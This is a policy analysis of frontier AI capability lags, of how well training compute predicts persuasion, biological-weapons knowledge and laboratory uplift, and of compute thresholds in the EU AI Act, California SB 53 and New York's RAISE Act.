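| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on familiar mathematics and science tests, but fell well behind on the first three. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, so developers can't easily train for either test. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. These are good reasons to trust its estimate more than DeepSeek's, although outsiders can't inspect PortBench to check whether it is fair.

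The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag much more than the statistical error in the score does. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points, which is about half a month of progress at that rate. Switching from CAISI's benchmarks to DeepSeek's changes the estimated lag by six months.

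CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about the same cyber capability as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts the Chinese model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. CAISI also found it much weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

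The overall lag fell from eight months to six, perhaps partly because the tests changed. The 15 benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment did not include ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly on that test, so leaving it out would probably have made the earlier lag look smaller.

According to the newer assessment, CAISI fits each country's trend line only to models that scored higher than every earlier model from that country, starting from OpenAI's o1. A band around each line shows which other straight lines are compatible with the results at the 95% confidence level. The band allows for uncertainty about the slope but assumes that progress follows a straight line, so the true path could leave the band if capability growth is accelerating.

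### Doubts about the score

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability, so a model with higher ability should be more likely to succeed on every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit this assumption well. It scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics tests, but 14 to 17 points lower on the cyber, PortBench and abstract reasoning tests. The overall lag of eight months is an average over areas where the lag may be close to zero or much longer. CAISI's separate cyber score is more useful for judging cyber risks.

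There may also be too few models to estimate their abilities reliably. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that human testing usually involves many people and fewer questions, while AI evaluation involves few models and many tasks. The models' abilities may also form clusters instead of being spread evenly. The researchers tested four estimation tools under 18,000 sets of conditions, using artificial results based on six real benchmarks so that they knew the correct answers. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities had an unusual distribution.

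The study did not examine CAISI's scores, and CAISI uses the simplest version of the method, which has the fewest quantities to estimate. Still, 35 models is a small sample by the standards of educational testing. Small differences in rank deserve little weight, but the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and similar token budgets, which makes the comparison fair but may not show each model's best performance. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolds and budgets. Using instructions that Z.ai suggested raised scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10%.

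### The open-weight lag in cyber

AISI's Trends Report used other organisations' data to estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months across general capabilities. The four-month figure came from an index of popular benchmarks and the eight-month figure from METR's time horizons. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open models may put more effort into popular benchmarks, or that their models may be worse at long tasks.

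In its own cyber tests, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

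AISI and CAISI separately found, using different tasks, that GLM-5.2's cyber capability was about four months behind the frontier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and AISI put it five months behind, but both figures can be right because CAISI's includes subjects other than cyber.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, released a month later, did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but still trailed the newest American models. GLM-5.2's lag was measured against models from February, before the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat those gains.

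The difference in capability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag shortens. If task length doubles every eight months and open models are eight months behind, closed models can handle tasks twice as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months and open models are 5.5 months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. Defenders would still have less time to prepare with the shorter lag.

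### Why growth per month is not growth per FLOP

AISI has not published a calculation that combines its doubling time with the growth of training compute to estimate what a larger training run would achieve. A rough version shows how much the answer depends on assumptions.

Suppose a model's time horizon is proportional to its training compute raised to some power, k. If k is 1, ten times as much compute gives a horizon ten times as long. If k is 0.5, it gives one about 3.2 times as long. The exponent follows from the two growth rates:

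k = log(yearly growth in horizon) / log(yearly growth in compute)

A 4.7-month doubling time means that the horizon grows 5.9-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and explains all of this progress, k is about 1.1. Counting efficiency gains of threefold or sixfold a year as well makes effective compute grow faster and lowers the exponent:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | k | Effect of ten times more training compute on the horizon | Growth in horizon per year if training compute stops growing |
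|---|---|---|---|---|
| No efficiency gain | 5 times | 1.10 | 13 times longer | None |
| Threefold efficiency gain | 15 times | 0.65 | 4.5 times longer | 2.1 times |
| Sixfold efficiency gain | 30 times | 0.52 | 3.3 times longer | 2.5 times |

All three rows fit the same 4.7-month trend but lead to very different forecasts. AISI estimated an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten times as much training compute would raise this to about three and a half hours in the first case and 53 minutes in the third. If a shortage of chips stopped training compute from growing, progress would end in the first case but continue in the others, with the horizon doubling every 9 to 12 months.

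The exponent k also changes with the doubling time. With AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold a year, and k is 0.65 even without any efficiency gain. The same exponent can therefore come from slow progress driven by compute alone or fast progress driven by compute and better methods.

Adding more record-holding models to the data wouldn't remove the confounding, because everything that might explain the trend improved over the same period. The calculation above also leaves out reasoning training aimed at software and security.

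Lags can lead to the same mistake. If training compute grows fivefold a year, leading developers used about a third as much eight months earlier, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek used a third as much as OpenAI.

To isolate the effect of training compute, researchers need models that differ in little else. The Trends Report contains one example. AISI and its collaborators measured how much conversations with different models changed people's views on political issues, and plotted the results against pre-training compute. Models with more compute were more persuasive. Open models of every size received the same chat training, so differences in post-training couldn't explain the trend among them. The study also included closed models, using Epoch AI's estimates where developers hadn't disclosed their compute.

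The persuasion study also found that post-training made more difference than model size, and AISI concluded that future gains in persuasiveness were more likely to come from better post-training than from larger models. This may not apply to cyber tasks, which involve long sequences of actions and have answers that a program can check. AISI has published no comparable experiment for its cyber horizons.

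## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capabilities

Safety institutes measure capability mainly because some abilities could help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or manipulating voters. Anyone who uses training compute to predict that harm relies on three claims:

- Models trained with more compute are more capable in general.
- Models that are more capable in general are better at the dangerous task in question.
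- Models that are better at that task lead to more harm.

Benchmark results support the claim that training compute predicts general capability, at least for average scores. The claims that it predicts performance on dangerous tasks and real harm need separate evidence, and the link to compute weakens at each step. Suppose, hypothetically, that the correlation is 0.9 between compute and general capability, 0.8 between general capability and performance on dangerous tasks, and 0.4 between that performance and real harm. If the relationships are linear and each factor acts only through the next one, the correlation between compute and harm is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.29, so compute would explain about 8% of the variation in harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same argument without numbers, calling capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a "very imperfect"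 one.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which AISI's Trends Report draws on, is the most direct test of how a risky ability, in this case persuasion, relates to training compute. The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

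To measure the effect of scale, they compared 17 models whose pre-training compute ranged from 7 × 10^21 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. (The study calls this "effective compute", but it means the plain total, with no adjustment for better methods.) The table shows how many percentage points of extra opinion change came with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Models | Extra change per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
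|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical chat training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The result is clearest for the open models, all of which the researchers trained on the same 100,000 conversations. It is much less certain for developers' own versions. The interval there ranges from a clear decline to a gain as large as the open models', and some of the compute figures are rough. For GPT-4.5, the researchers multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders said.

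The gains from scale are also small compared with what developers can achieve in other ways. The leading models shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, according to the version of the study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. The fitted line predicts 12.2 points for a model with ten times as much compute and 13.8 for one with a hundred times as much. The other methods compare as follows:

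| Change | Extra opinion change |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 points |
| A hundred times more training compute | 3.19 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, closed models | 0.63 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
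| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 points |

The GPT-4o result comes from comparing the August 2024 and March 2025 versions, which probably had the same pre-training compute. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times as much to get the same improvement by scaling alone. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, even though they probably used about 6 and 12 times as much compute.

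Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6 when a second model chose its replies. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little compute could build highly persuasive systems. The experiment supports this less well than it seems to, because the system as tested needed a large model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, to choose each reply. A small model might choose replies almost as well, but the study didn't try one. Fine-tuning the open models on 9,000 persuasive conversations, which a small group could do more easily, had no reliable effect.

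The methods that worked seem to have done so mostly by adding information to the conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But the claims were often wrong, and when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A count of training operations would not reflect either the instruction or the drop in accuracy.

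### From changing opinions to causing harm

A nine-minute conversation that shifts an opinion by 10 points isn't harmful in itself. Whether it could lead to harm depends partly on how persuasive AI is compared with people who already do this work, and on how long the effect lasts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied both questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

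The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000, but the AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The difference was 5.9 points when the models were compared with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

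In the last experiment, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People were giving away real money, so AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers.

Much of that advantage came from speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Limiting message length and speed can therefore remove the AI's lead over experts without changing its training compute.

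The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, however, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

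A campaign that reached people shortly before a vote might not need a lasting effect, but it would have to get them to spend about 15 minutes reading a chatbot's arguments, which the participants were paid to do. Access to voters may matter more than a few extra points of persuasiveness. The 2026 experiments compared AI with people and weren't designed to compare models by training compute, so they don't show whether larger models would do more damage.

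### Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons

Researchers can't test weapons-related abilities as directly as persuasion, so they often begin by testing knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared WMDP scores with general capability in 26 chat models, and with training compute in the 21 that had compute estimates.

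They built a general capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks with PCA, the technique Ruan and colleagues also used. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in exactly the same order. Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that more hazardous knowledge counted as less safe, which made their published correlations negative. With the sign changed back, the results are:

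| Subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are strong. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so a test of hazardous knowledge tracked general capability more closely than one typical benchmark tracks another. This is the best evidence that compute predicts a dangerous ability, but it applies only to the ability to answer questions.

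With 21 models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.96, if the models are independent. Several came from the same families, so the true uncertainty is greater. Smaller samples can be very misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between a general knowledge test and one measure of how well models recognise safe behaviour was 0.85 for the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20 models.

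Ren and colleagues' models also ranged widely, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. Correlations are usually lower within a narrower range, so the 2024 data can't show how well compute would distinguish the 20 largest models from one another.

More recent scores suggest that WMDP itself can no longer do this for chemistry. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 76.5% on the 408 chemistry questions, with a margin of error of about four points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2 and 77% for Kimi K3. Separate teams ran the tests, so small differences mean little. But open models' chemistry scores hardly changed over this period, even though the models became much better at attacking computer networks.

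Training data also matters. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the two models built for programming, Qwen3-Coder and CWM, scored only about 65% on chemistry. A developer can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, and WMDP was designed partly to test such methods. If they work, a model can have less knowledge of weapons than one would expect from its training compute.

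A model may also know an answer but refuse to give it. Ren and colleagues tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around such refusals. Resistance correlated only weakly with training compute, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.23. Two models with the same compute and knowledge could therefore pose quite different risks, depending on their safeguards and on whether anyone can download and alter the models.

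### From written advice to laboratory work

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that WMDP mainly measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a procedure. To get closer to practical use, AISI asked people with no scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to AISI's Trends Report, those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

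An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success were 4.7 times as high, but the success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, the same odds ratio would give about 54% for the AI group, or 2.7 times the rate, which is still a large effect. AISI also found that models gave up to 90% better troubleshooting advice than human experts, and it confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols were feasible.

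The largest published test of whether such help leads to success in the laboratory found much less benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

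Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task. They had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

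Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial had too few successes to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, and better evidence that the work was hard for both groups.

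Other measures from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

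Even the top of that range is well below what one might expect from strong test scores. One reason is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't use. A beginner also may not notice a wrong answer. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models often gave them incorrect sequences. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or good technique look like.

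The trial could overstate real risk because it gave participants a working laboratory, materials and separate tasks, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to arrange and combine alone. It could also understate the risk, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models date from mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers, so blocked requests probably don't explain the weak result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models.

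Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge well in 2024, and AI greatly improved written protocols, but the measured help with physical work in the trial was small and uncertain. A tenfold increase in compute might add little to what a beginner can do in a laboratory if larger models gain mostly in knowledge, but it could add a lot if they also get better at noticing a beginner's mistakes from photographs. The trial can't distinguish these cases because participants chose freely among the models and could use several at once.

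### Specialised biological models

Biological design tools raise concerns alongside language models. They learn from protein or DNA sequences and do one kind of task, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein. They are valuable in medicine, but some could also help a skilled person make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. They are less useful to beginners, who would still have to do the laboratory work.

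Biological design tools also need very little compute. RoseTTAFold, a widely used open-source model that predicts protein structures, has 130 million parameters. Its developers trained it on eight chips in four weeks, using at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). Training cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 27,000 times higher than the compute used. RoseTTAFold isn't an example of a dangerous model, but it shows how little compute a leading biological design tool can require.

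The US government tried to allow for this difference in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the general threshold alone, a developer could have trained a biological model with hundreds of times as much compute as a typical biological tool without having to report it.

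Even the lower threshold was about 270 times RoseTTAFold's compute. A threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover many university groups and small companies. Heim and Koessler note that biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and are unsure whether a compute threshold for biology makes sense at all. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* calls compute controls impractical for these tools.

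Defining a biological model is also difficult. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on biological sequences alone, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the order's lower reporting threshold. If the developer adds slightly more than the same amount of ordinary text, biological data becomes the minority and the threshold rises to 10^26 FLOP. Training compute roughly doubles, but the developer no longer has to report the model, even though it may be just as capable in biology.

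*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes rating the risk of biological AI models by what they could do if misused, who can get access to them, and how serious the consequences would be, without using training compute. It classes models that analyse data or screen large collections of molecules as low risk, and systems that run laboratory experiments by themselves as high risk. A model's risk level can change if its developer releases it to more people. These factors are more closely related to harm than compute is, but officials would have to judge each model separately, and experts may disagree.

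### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can help an institute with limited staff decide which models to examine. In an invented example, developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them exceed the threshold. Eight of those 20 have a seriously dangerous ability, as do only two of the other 980, both small biological models.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 12 |
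| Below the threshold | 2 | 978 |

The institute has to test 20 models instead of 1,000 and finds eight of the ten dangerous ones. Compute only has to correlate roughly with danger to be useful for choosing which models to test, and Ren and colleagues' correlations suggest that it does for general language models. The institute and the developers spend some time on the 12 harmless models before testing clears them.

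The two missed models are the bigger problem, since nobody tests them. The institute could lower the threshold to find them, but to include models as small as RoseTTAFold, it might have to test most of the 1,000. If the threshold stays fixed, the institute is likely to miss more models over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Post-training can already make a model more persuasive than a much larger one.

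*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts using training compute for an initial sorting of models but opposes using it directly for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Those decisions need evidence about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the people who could misuse it. This seems right, given how much the persuasion and laboratory results depended on things other than the model's size.

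A second filter could catch some of the small models. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the JRC by Vanschoren (2025), argues that high capability doesn't always mean high risk and that less advanced models can still be dangerous. It recommends costly safety tests for models that exceed a capability threshold and for models meant for high-risk fields, whatever their general ability. Under this approach, the two biological models in the example would be tested because of their purpose.

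This works best when developers are open about what a model is for. A company selling a protein-design tool has good reason to advertise its purpose. But someone who downloads a general open-weight model and trains it further on biological data may not tell anyone, and the extra training could fall far below a compute threshold.

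## Training compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a first filter. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP goes into a class with extra duties unless its provider can show that it doesn't belong there, and officials can add models trained with less compute. American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and leave less room to judge individual models.

### The EU's presumption

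The Act's extra duties apply to models "with systemic risk". These are models with high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. Nobody can establish this before a model exists, so Article 51 presumes it for any general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding this threshold shifts the burden of proof to the provider without proving that the model is dangerous.

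Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider of an open-source model also loses the exemption from keeping technical documentation.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, because by then they have already reserved the chips. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting compute. If pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider later planned another 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, it would have to notify the Commission at that point.

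Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer notify officials when it commits its chips, when training ends and when the model is final. Their summary puts the first notification three to four weeks before training starts, but a table in the study puts it between a few days and two weeks before. In either case, officials would hear about a model before anyone could test it.

### Rebuttal and designation

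A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. As evidence, the Commission accepts benchmark results and, for an unfinished model, forecasts based on scaling. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one at 10^26. Safeguards don't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has risks for the provider to manage.

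The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as the best models improve, so a provider whose arguments would have failed in 2024 might succeed in 2027 with the same model. Rebuttals could therefore partly substitute for raising the threshold, but officials would have to examine each model separately.

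The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. After six months, a provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

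Members of the AI Act's scientific panel took up their posts in June 2026, and in November they discussed their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Such work could help officials recognise a dangerous model that was trained with little compute.

### The lower line and modified models

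The guidelines also use training compute to define general-purpose models. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation.

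The figure comes from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated that eight widely used models of roughly that size each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed a different figure during its consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its smaller examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

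This lower threshold has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

When one company modifies another's model, the guidelines use a relative threshold. The second company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal line instead:

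| Original model | Line for the modification if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| With systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications reach a third today. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties for the modified version.

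The rule doesn't apply to a provider that changes its own model. The Commission treats everything the provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the compute used for later updates counts toward that model's total.

### Has the threshold changed?

The EU's threshold still seems to be 10^25 FLOP as of December 2026. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

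An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July neither suspended nor postponed the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The Commission's account of the scientific panel's November meeting doesn't mention the threshold.

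There is no reliable count of the models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which gives a rough minimum for that date because all of them would also be above 10^25.

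The number of models matters because few officials are available to supervise them. The Commission's unit for the most advanced models had 37 officials when its powers began in August 2026, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. With 30 models, the unit would have more than one official per model. With 200, each official would have to supervise five or six, and some providers would also be contesting their classification.

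### The American lines

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the two rules covered roughly the same developers. Epoch AI estimates that no model above the general threshold had been released when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

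California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other major modifications. Every developer above the threshold must publish certain information when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, California's technology department must review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes.

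New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's and adopted the $500 million revenue test.

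| Rule | Training compute | Additional test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Provider can rebut, and officials can designate smaller models | Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| US executive order | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Separate reporting of large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Took effect in January 2026 |
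| RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A revenue test spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Under such a test, a well-funded new company with no revenue could train one of the largest models in the world and still have fewer duties than an established rival, whereas the EU's rule treats both companies alike.

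### The JRC study's advice

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the 10^25 threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At the price they cite for compute, 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $70 million.

The two parts of this advice may already conflict. If Epoch AI's projection of 30 models is right, officials who wanted to cover only the top 20 would need a threshold above 10^26.

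Under the proposal in the study's summary, officials would review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly efficiency is rising. Because training compute roughly doubles every six months, the threshold would have to be high enough after each review to allow for the models that arrive before the next one.

The main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent body instead. Its staff would build expertise and could respond quickly to a breakthrough, whereas with fixed review dates, companies might time their development around them. The disadvantage is that the threshold could be lowered during a training run, so a developer that started below it could finish above it. To reduce this uncertainty, the study suggests that officials publish the range in which they expect the threshold to move. Since most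 large runs last two to six months, even a six-month forecast would be useful.

Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute, so that it rises automatically. If the largest run grew four- to fivefold a year, a record-setting model would stay above the threshold for about 17 to 20 months. But developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would raise it to 2 × 10^26 and might free its own older models from the extra duties. The method also ignores efficiency gains, so the study doesn't rely on it alone.

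Enforcing any threshold also depends on officials finding out about the training runs that exceed it. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, mapping large computing clusters and protecting employees who report violations. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declared, although such a model might have better training data. Most large clusters and chip suppliers are outside the EU, so identifying customers and mapping clusters would need other countries' cooperation.

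### Reasons to lower the line and reasons to raise it

As methods improve, a government has to lower its compute threshold to keep covering the same capability. If it instead wants to cover only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold because the largest training runs keep growing.

Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right line for both purposes at the end of 2023. Three years later, the two goals would require very different lines:

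| Goal | Assumed yearly change | Line at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability | Compute needed falls threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Cover the same capability | Compute needed falls sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Keep pace with the largest runs | Compute grows fourfold | 6.4 × 10^26 |
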